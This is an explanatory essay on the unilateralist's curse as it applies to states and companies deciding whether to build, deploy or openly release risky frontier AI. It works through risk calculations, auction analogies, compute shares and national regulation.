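# The unilateralist's curse among states deciding whether to build or deploy risky AI

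## What the unilateralist's curse is

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a risky step based on its own estimate of the step's value. The group will take harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everybody. The standard account is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In its hypothetical example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

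The twentieth nation may be right, since it may have noticed something the others missed. The argument is about what to expect before anyone knows how the step will turn out, and what happens over many such cases.

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can take a step, or block one, whatever the other members do. (Blocking covers the mirror-image case, such as a veto in the UN Security Council.) For a step like the aerosol release, the argument rests on six premises:

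1. Several actors can each take the step.
2. One is enough. Once any actor has taken the step, it makes no difference whether the others take it too.
3. The effects fall on everyone, including the actors that declined.
4. Every actor wants the common good, and would take the step only if it did more good than harm overall.
5. No actor knows the step's true value. Each makes its own estimate, with some error, and acts if that estimate comes out positive.
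6. The value of the step does not depend on who takes it.

If the step is in fact harmful, the risk of a mistaken release grows with the number of actors able to make one, because each might overestimate the step's value enough to take it.

The fourth premise requires the actors to have good intentions and also to share a standard of what counts as good, since otherwise the step would have no single true value. They may differ only over how the step measures up to that standard. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), the working paper behind the article, leaves the standard open. It could be total wellbeing, fairly distributed wellbeing, or something that includes goods other than wellbeing. The fifth premise describes what the literature calls a naive actor, one that relies on its own estimate without considering what the others' restraint might imply. The sixth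 premise rules out the view that a step would be fine if one actor took it but disastrous if another did.

The unilateralist's curse doesn't require selfish or biased actors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the true value of a step is −1, where zero means no net effect, and five nations estimate it at −2.2, −1.7, −1.0, −0.4 and +0.3. The errors add up to zero, so the average estimate is exactly right. The four nations with negative estimates decline. The fifth wants the best for everyone, but it goes ahead because it has made an honest mistake of ordinary size.

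The five nations' errors cancel out when averaged, but the outcome doesn't reflect that average, because the two nations that were too pessimistic cannot undo what the fifth has done. If the step had been a good one, the group would have missed out only if all five had badly underestimated it. So the rule of acting whenever your own estimate is positive works well for good steps and badly for harmful ones.

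Selfishness and bias can make matters worse. A selfish actor may take a step that is good for itself and bad for the world, even with perfect information, and an optimistic actor may overrate a harmful step even when no other actors are involved. Bostrom and colleagues treat both problems as separate from the curse. They also consider the case where every actor is biased towards pessimism. The curse might then usefully offset some of the excess caution, but as long as large errors remain possible, adding actors still raises the chance that one of them wrongly goes ahead.

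### The winner's curse

The idea derives from the winner's curse in auctions. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, retells their reasoning. Suppose a tract is worth the same amount to every bidder, and each company asks its own experts how much oil the tract holds. Some experts guess much too high and others much too low, though the average may be correct. Companies with high guesses tend to bid more, so the winner is likely to be one whose experts guessed too high, and it either loses money or earns less than it expected. The formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports the engineers' hypothesis that even if estimates are right on average for all the tracts on offer, they tend to be too high for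 the tracts a company wins.

Thaler reports that the economists Max Bazerman and William Samuelson tested this by auctioning jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. Over 48 auctions, the students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about two dollars. A group can therefore be too pessimistic on average and still produce an outcome that is too optimistic.

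Larger groups of bidders also did worse in experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin. Groups of three to five usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction on average, where fully rational bidders would have made $4.68. Bidders should be more cautious in a larger group, because beating six rivals is stronger evidence of having guessed too high than beating two, but the bidders in the larger groups bid more aggressively.

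The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One team of economists found that, of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, 62% were dry and only 22% were profitable. Another team, using different assumptions about prices and discount rates, concluded that the companies had made money overall. But 12 of the 18 main bidders in that second analysis would have earned more by cutting all their bids, which is consistent with the curse.

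Bostrom and colleagues keep the auction's structure but change the actors' goals. A bidder decides whether the tract is worth the price to itself, while an actor in a unilateralist situation decides whether the step is good for everyone. An auction also normally has a winner, whereas a unilateral step happens only if the highest estimate of its value is above zero, so an obviously terrible step might not be taken by anyone. Finally, an oil company that overpays bears the loss itself, but a mistaken unilateral step does just as much harm to the actors that judged it correctly.

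Other work in decision theory is more favorable to large groups. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes how it applies to majority votes between two options. If each voter is more likely than not to be right (competence) and their errors are unrelated (independence), the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. The strongest version of the conclusion, that a huge group is practically infallible, probably claims too much. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the same entry that it rests on unjustified premises, partly because competence and independence are in tension, but they defend the modest version, that larger groups are more reliable.

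Bostrom and colleagues observe that the curse is in a sense the reverse of this theorem, and they describe the contrast in terms of estimates instead of votes. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to settle near the true value, but its highest estimate tends to climb further above it, because each new member might make an extreme estimate. Extra members therefore help a group that decides by average or majority and harm one in which any member can act alone. The five nations above had enough information between them to decide correctly, and would have voted four to one against the step, but they had no procedure for using that information.

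### Rabbits in Australia

Bostrom and colleagues give the introduction of rabbits to Australia as a historical case with a clearly bad outcome. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, had some sent from England for hunting, and reportedly remarked that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Twenty-four arrived at Melbourne on Christmas Day. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* gives the number as thirteen. The likely explanation, from the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, is that thirteen were sent and they bred before or during the eighty-day journey. Within fifty years rabbits had spread across most of the continent. Australians built some 320,000 kilometres of rabbit-proof fencing and later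 released a virus to kill them, but rabbits still cost the economy more than $200 million a year.

In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) used genetic data from 187 rabbits to test whether one man's release was enough to cause the invasion. Of the 62 rabbits from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres. The group's ancestry traced back to south-west England, where Austin's family had caught the wild rabbits.

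So many people could have released rabbits, one was enough, and everyone suffered the harm. The case fits badly in other respects. Alves and colleagues cite records of more than ninety earlier importations, at least 30% of them reported as releases into the wild, so Austin's neighbours had not been holding back out of concern for the continent. Those earlier rabbits were mostly domestic and did not spread. Austin's had wild ancestry, which probably made the difference, so the value of releasing rabbits did depend on whose they were. Austin also wanted them for hunting, which contributes little to the common good. The case is good evidence that one person can impose permanent harm on everybody else, but weak evidence for the subtler claim that the most optimistic of many careful and public-spirited judges tends to decide.

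### Frontier AI and the step in question

Armstrong (2016) accepted the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* but questioned how often the curse matters. Armstrong wrote that it seems very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, because governments are used to settling such matters through long and tedious negotiation. The curse should matter most where society has not yet built such protections: where there is a small chance of an extreme loss, where regulation is weak, or where the technology is new. Armstrong named future artificial intelligence as a case of all three.

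The AI systems at issue are general-purpose. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) explains that this term covers models that can perform a wide range of tasks rather than a single function. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so which systems qualify changes from year to year.

To apply the argument to AI, we have to specify which step the actors are deciding on, and there are at least three. A developer can build a system by training it. It can deploy the system by putting it to use, for instance by letting customers reach it over the internet while the system stays on the developer's computers. Or it can release the system with open weights, which means publishing the model's numerical parameters so anyone can download and adapt them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns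 that nobody can contain the model after such a release, and that other people can modify it to bypass its built-in safeguards.

The three steps differ in how far anyone can reverse them. A developer can withdraw a service that runs on its own machines but cannot recall published weights. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse does not require an irreversible step. It takes a milder form when the step is reversible: actors waste resources on undoing mistakes, harm may occur before anyone notices it, and those who disagree may repeatedly do and undo the same thing.

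People disagree about whether building a risky AI is dangerous even if no one uses it. If only use causes harm, a state can build a system, examine it and still decide not to deploy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building the AI is enough to cause the catastrophe, which would leave no second decision to make. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which analyses the book's argument, quotes a draft treaty that covers both possibilities. Its parties would promise not to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and to prevent all such development within their borders.

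Companies do much of this building and releasing, and national law could solve the problem among companies in a single country. If a government decides on behalf of all its laboratories, the most optimistic laboratory can no longer decide for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", a general rule of acting alone less often, and one way they recommend following it is to defer to existing laws and institutions wherever that would remove the group's bias. But they note that many international matters have no relevant international law. Deferring to national laws would then create a new unilateralist situation between nations, since the nation with the highest opinion of the step is the most likely to allow it. If nineteen governments forbid the release of a model's weights and one permits it, every company can obey its own country's law, and people in all twenty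 countries will still be able to download the model.

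## How the number of actors and the size of their errors set the risk

The chance that one government permits a harmful step that the others would forbid depends on how many governments can act, how harmful the step really is, and how large the errors in their estimates tend to be. Bostrom and colleagues combine these factors in a short formula. They plot most of their results as curves and print few numbers, so the figures below are new calculations unless attributed to a named work.

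A state's estimate of the step's value is V* + d, where V* is the step's true value to everyone together and d is the state's error. A naive state acts whenever its estimate is above zero, so it takes a harmful step whenever its error is bigger than the harm. If V* is −1, it acts only if it overrates the step by more than 1.

How often that happens depends on how the errors are distributed. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no higher than x. The probability that a given state wrongly goes ahead is

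p = 1 − F(−V*)

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of errors then fall between −1 and +1, and the rest are split evenly above and below that range. The probability of an error above +1 is therefore 15.9%, which is the value of p when V* is −1.

Nothing happens only if every state holds back. One state does so with probability 1 − p, or 84.1%. If the states' errors are independent, the probability that all N of them do so is 0.841 multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

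P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The risk P is 29% with two states, 40% with three, 58% with five, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. With four states it is 49.9%, so it first passes 50% with five, although Bostrom and colleagues write that it does so with four. The first few extra states raise the risk most. The second adds 13 percentage points, while the tenth adds about three.

The group is much less likely to go wrong when the step is good. If V* is +1 instead of −1, five states all fail to take the step in only about one in 10,000 cases. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts the formula but stresses that it describes only naive actors.

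The formula requires only a value for p, so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve. If ten states each judge a harmful step correctly nine times out of ten, at least one will take it about 65% of the time. To keep the risk below 5% with five states, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

### More states or larger errors

Setting the standard deviation of the errors to 1 also fixes the unit of value, so a true value of −1 means a harm about as large as a typical error. If the harm and the errors both grew tenfold, P would stay the same. But with five states and V* held at −1, halving the errors cuts P from 58% to 11%, and doubling them raises it to 84%. As errors grow without limit, each state's choice becomes close to random, with even odds of going ahead, and P approaches 97%.

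By this measure, reducing states' errors can lower the risk more than reducing the number of states. Five states with the smaller errors pose less risk (11%) than a single state with the original errors (16%).

A related problem, the optimizer's curse, helps to explain why. The option that looks best among several tends to turn out worse than expected. *Optimizer's curse*, an Effective Altruism Forum page, quotes an example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimate of each has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it is too high by about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

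In a unilateralist situation, the estimates all concern the same step, but the arithmetic is identical. The highest of five estimates overshoots by 1.16 on average, so if the true value is −1, the most optimistic state typically estimates a benefit of 0.16. Going from three actors to thirty only a little more than doubles the overshoot, but the overshoot grows in direct proportion to the size of the errors.

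The number of actors still matters, and a first guess at it can be far off. Bostrom and colleagues' climate example has twenty nations able to release aerosols. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, examined who could carry out a rapid programme that cools the planet by 1°C by mid-century. Only the United States and China could do so at scale over other nations' objections, according to the Salata Institute's *New paper*. At V* = −1, going from twenty states to two lowers the risk from 97% to 29%. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, also concludes that the danger of unilateral deployment is overstated.

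The number of actors, N, should include only the states that could build or deploy a risky AI despite opposition, which may be far fewer than the states that have the basic technology. The risk is substantial even with two such states.

### Correlated, biased and unequal errors

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the states' errors are independent, and governments that read the same studies will share some mistakes. Suppose the correlation between any two states' errors is 0.5, meaning that half the variance in each state's error comes from a source they all share. At V* = −1, the risk with five states falls from 58% to 41%, about the same as with three independent states. With ten states it falls from 82% to 54%. If the correlation is perfect, all the states make the same estimate, and the risk is 15.9% however many there are.

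Correlation between states' errors also makes their pooled judgment less accurate. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If five states with independent errors averaged their estimates, the average would wrongly favor the step only 1.3% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 it would do so 9.8% of the time, and at perfect correlation 15.9%. The curse is the gap between what happens when any state can act alone and what the group would do if it pooled its judgment. That gap shrinks as correlation rises, partly because the pooled judgment gets worse.

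The 41% is also an average, and the chance in a given case depends heavily on whether the studies everyone relied on were wrong, and in which direction. If the shared part of the error is one standard deviation too optimistic, the chance that at least one of the five acts is 87%, compared with 4% if it is one standard deviation too pessimistic.

A shared bias, unlike a shared random error, shifts judgments in the same direction every time. Suppose all five states tend to overrate steps of this kind by 0.5, while their remaining errors are independent. Each then wrongly goes ahead 31% of the time, and the group's risk rises from 58% to 84%. If they tend to underrate such steps by 0.5 instead, the group's risk falls to 29%, but with ten equally pessimistic states it is 50%.

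States may also differ in how well they judge. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) gives the general formula, in which the chance that nobody acts is the product of each actor's chance of holding back. If four careful states make errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them acts by mistake at V* = −1 is 9%. Adding one careless state, with a standard deviation of 2, raises that chance to 37%.

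Making the four careful states infallible would reduce the risk only to 31%, while bringing the careless state up to their current standard would reduce it to 11%. When any state can act alone, the risk can depend more on how well the worst assessor judges than on how well the best ones do.

### Steps that nobody can undo

The formula describes a single round of decisions, but governments that hold back from an irreversible step can reconsider it later, and a decision to take it is final. Suppose five states reconsider the step every year, with new, independent errors each time. After two years they have had ten chances to make a mistake, and the risk has risen from 58% to 82%. After three years it is 93%. Real governments would carry much of last year's error into this year's review, so the risk would climb more slowly.

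Irreversibility also changes the value of acting now. An irreversible step might be equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. Taking it at once is worth +0.5 on average, so a state that compares only benefits and harms will go ahead. But if a year of research would reveal the true value, a state that waits and acts only on good news can expect +1, minus any loss from the delay. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, discusses this benefit of waiting in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis, under the name quasi-option value. The idea applies when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

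A state that leaves out the benefit of waiting will overrate acting now, even if its other figures are right. If all the states leave it out, they share an optimistic bias, and an omission worth 0.5 would raise the five-state risk from 58% to 84%, as before. In a unilateralist situation, that benefit also lasts only as long as every other state waits.

### The objection that a terrible step would tempt nobody

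Critics can reply that the curse matters little in the cases people worry about most, because even the most optimistic state will recognize a plainly terrible step. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues similarly that in areas that call for particular caution, such as sharing weapons technology, the possible harms are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

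One way to test this is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability that someone acts multiplied by the harm if they do. For five states with independent errors and a standard deviation of 1, the results are:

| True value of the step | Chance that a given state goes ahead | Chance that at least one of five does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 84% | 0.42 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 58% | 0.58 |
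| −1.5 | 6.7% | 29% | 0.44 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 0.22 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 0.02 |

The expected loss is greatest when the harm is about as large as a typical error. If the harm is small, some state almost always goes ahead but little is lost, and if it is very large, almost no state is tempted. The peak shifts only modestly with the number of states, from a harm of about 0.8 times the typical error with two states to about 1.4 times with twenty. The optimizer's curse behaves similarly, in that Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

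So the objection is right about some steps. At a true value of −3, it would take more than 500 independent states, over twice as many as exist, to make a mistaken step more likely than not. A proof in Bostrom and colleagues' working paper shows that if errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it, nobody ever acts, however large the group. The objection holds completely in that case, but in every other case the risk approaches certainty as the group grows.

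But the table measures harm relative to the size of the errors, and a very harmful step can also be very hard to judge. Such a step is unlikely to go ahead only when the errors are small compared with the harm. If the true value is −3 and the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the probability that at least one of five states goes ahead is 58%, the same as in the original example, and the expected loss is three times as large, at about 1.7.

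The low figures at the bottom of the table also depend on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. Distributions with fatter tails make extreme errors more common, even with the same standard deviation. With one standard example (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), the five-state risk at −3 rises from 0.7% to 3.4%. This matters for rare disasters, since there are few past cases to correct a bad estimate. Armstrong pointed out in a 2016 response to the original article that conclusions about such risks come mostly from models, so different actors reach very different views and the curse is stronger.

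*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also makes the broader claim that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the harms. That can be true even if the curse exists. Suppose the true values of possible steps follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad steps are equally common. Averaged over all the steps they consider, five naive states gain 0.40 from the good ones and lose 0.19 from the bad ones, a net benefit of 0.21. If only one of the five could act, the net benefit would be 0.28. Freedom to act alone is beneficial on balance in both cases, but the four extra actors reduce the benefit.

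For AI, then, the objection depends on both how great the danger is and how clearly governments can see it. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, the objection holds only if every government able to build it can see that it would.

The value of building very capable AI is hard to judge partly because it may depend on a small probability of an enormous loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth +1 and catastrophe −20. Building is then worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 5%. If the true chance is 10%, the expected value of building is −1.1. A government that estimates the chance at 4% will calculate an expected value of +0.16 and go ahead. Its estimate is wrong by six percentage points, and nobody can check such a probability against past cases.

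## Whether states meet the conditions of the argument

Very few states count towards N if the step is building frontier AI. At the end of 2026, only the United States and China could build it, with China some months behind. Far more states could deploy an existing model, because companies keep publishing the weights of models only a few months behind the best.

### Which states could build frontier AI

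Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power, or compute, is the usual measure of who could build one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which traces chips through customs records, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

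Two broader measures show a smaller gap between China and the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts "notable" models, which researchers pick by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps data centres building by building.

| | United States | China | Next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
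| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 18% across all other countries |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK 1 each |
| Data centre capacity, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 15 GW in the rest of Asia-Pacific; about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |

The next tier of countries is further from the frontier than its share of compute suggests, because its chips are spread among many owners in many countries. Poleg breaks down Epoch AI's model database by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI, Germany, Japan and France used to lead in supercomputing, but by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in AI clusters.

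Cost is one reason few states could build frontier AI alone. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025) project that the most expensive training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computers for the 2028 run will cost $20.6 billion. They argue that no mid-sized economy could keep up alone without something like a wartime economy, though a group of them could reach the frontier by pooling chips, researchers and data. Such a partnership would add one independent actor if its members decided everything jointly, but several if each member received its own copy of the weights.

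A mid-sized state would also need other countries' help to get the chips. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A state that wanted to build over the objections of the United States and its allies would therefore need to have enough chips before the dispute began.

China has some of the same weakness. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as its American rival Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of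 cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, and found that the largest American site has about 14 times as much.

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than those figures suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model on an index of AI benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. American laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real gap between the two countries could be wider.

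The gap also looks wider on skills that could do serious damage. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the best open-weight model in that comparison is also Chinese. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months, after Washington and American laboratories moved in November to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models' outputs as training data.

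At each new level of capability, then, one country can build for some months before a second one can. In the earlier formula, with a true value of −1, the risk of a mistaken step is 16% during those months and 29% once both countries have had the chance to act. But the formula assumes that each state's ability to act doesn't depend on what the other does, and China has moved quickly partly by learning from American models. If the United States did not build a system, China would probably take longer to become able to build it.

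#### What falling costs would do to the count

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, a result that takes a $1.1 billion training run in 2026 would cost about $49 million in 2029, even if chips got no cheaper. Across the plausible range, the cost would be between about $7 million and $185 million. Dozens of governments and many companies could afford such a run.

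Training at the frontier, by contrast, is getting more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the leading training run will more than double every year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolates that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would have two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%.

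The number of capable states depends on where the danger starts. If only the newest and largest systems are dangerous, the number may stay at two for years. If the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen, the number begins at one or two and then climbs. At a true value of −1, the risk that at least one state goes ahead would rise to 58% with five capable states and 82% with ten.

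A low threshold can make the number of states able to build risky AI look large today. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes any model above a level of computation that can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars to reach. That is a reasonable way to track the spread of AI, but a listed country may be spending only a thousandth of what is needed at the frontier.

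### Building, deploying and releasing

The count of two applies only to building. A state or company can deploy any model whose weights it holds, and can publish those weights without further investment.

| Step | Who could take it at the end of 2026 | What a change of mind could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Developers in the United States and, some months later, China | The developer can delete the system, unless building it was enough to cause the harm |
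| Commercial deployment | The developer and, once the weights are public, almost anyone with enough servers | The developer can withdraw its own service, but not copies that others run |
| Open-weight release | Anyone who holds the weights, including a thief | In practice, nothing |

These steps affect one another. Once one holder publishes a model, every other state can deploy it without building its own, so a single release can raise the number of possible deployers from a handful of states to well over a hundred. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) name open-weight release as one way smaller powers and armed groups might gain access to highly capable AI, though they do not forecast when.

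Releasing a model's weights also limits how long anyone else can keep its capabilities restricted. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched a model that Anthropic had put on sale 64 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months. If those lags persist, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous capability on its own servers can expect it to be freely available within half a year, unless the companies that publish weights also hold back.

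The same lag makes a release less harmful than it would be at the frontier. Defenders have had some months to use a model at least as good to find and repair the weaknesses an attacker would look for. But those months help only against threats that people can prepare for in time.

Governments have so far left this choice mostly to companies. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to become more involved as open models come close to threatening national security, because security agencies in the leading states would then press to stop their release.

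### Companies and governments as deciders

Most of the actors are companies. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from industry alone and one came from universities alone. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, concludes that private corporations increasingly control access to frontier models and the direction of research.

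A government does not automatically control such a company on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the countries where firms are headquartered from those where the work takes place. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with four positions on its territory and one held by its own firms. They stress that neither headquarters nor local operations establish government control.

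If no law requires approval, a country with five companies capable of building or deploying a risky AI system contains five actors. A licensing law makes the government an actor too, because a company can then go ahead only if the government agrees. Suppose a harmful step has a true value of −1, and each company estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If companies go ahead when their estimates are positive, at least one does so 58% of the time. If the government must also approve the step, and judges it independently in the same way, the figure falls to 9%.

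That protection depends on what other countries do. If a second country has five capable companies and no licensing law, the risk across both countries is 62%. It would be 82% if neither country had such a law and 18% if both did.

The United States is somewhere between the two arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest towards letting the state decide, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

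A power to block a model's release is weaker than a requirement to approve it, because the model is released if officials miss the danger or act too late, whereas an approval requirement would hold it back in those cases. Even MONITOR's requirement applies before release but not before training, so it would come too late if building the system were enough to cause the catastrophe.

None of the three is law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, includes outside audits, incident reports and duties that grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor. Companies also try to shape the legislation. Hashim (2026) argues in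 *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

Export controls let a government decide whether some AI technology can be transferred abroad. China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users. These rules might not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website or app, and they do not stop a Chinese company from building a system at home.

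### Whether governments' estimates differ

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and about two dozen other countries agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Their policies have since diverged. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, but one of Britain's objections was that the text did too little on national security. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed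 a new global organisation for AI cooperation and called for a balance between development and security.

By 2026 American officials were treating the American lead as a reason to regulate lightly. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop and that the president's light-touch approach was working. His statement came after government tests found an earlier Kimi model well behind American ones at cyberattacks. Chatham House describes Britain as putting innovation before regulation, and other middle powers as betting on AI for growth.

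These positions are weak evidence of how great governments think the danger is. None includes an estimate of the probability of catastrophe or the value of going ahead. A government might favor building because it thinks the risk is small, or because it accepts a large risk to the world for a national advantage. Only the first would be the kind of honest mistake that produces the curse. It is hard to infer a government's reasons from its decision. Britain and the United States, for example, made the same decision in Paris but gave different reasons for it.

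There is better evidence that informed people disagree about the danger. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and about half of that group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. In the invented example with a gain of 1 and a catastrophe worth −20, building was worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 5%. Researchers gave estimates both above and below that threshold, so governments that took advice from different researchers could reach opposite decisions in good faith.

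Specialists in international security also disagree about whether a faster AI race would help or harm, as well as by how much. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period when states are unsure what their rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might make the world more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Depending on whose argument it accepted, a government could see moving fast as a service to everyone or as reckless.

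### Shared evidence and separate errors

Governments' errors are at best partly independent, because governments draw on much of the same evidence. The American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published one set of results, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. If the test measured the model's abilities poorly, it misled both governments.

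Governments also depend on the same companies for information about AI systems. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code, model size or training data size for several of their largest systems. Outside governments must rely largely on what those companies choose to publish or show them, so one company's mistake or omission can affect many governments' estimates at once. Errors in the international scientific reports that governments commission can have a similar effect.

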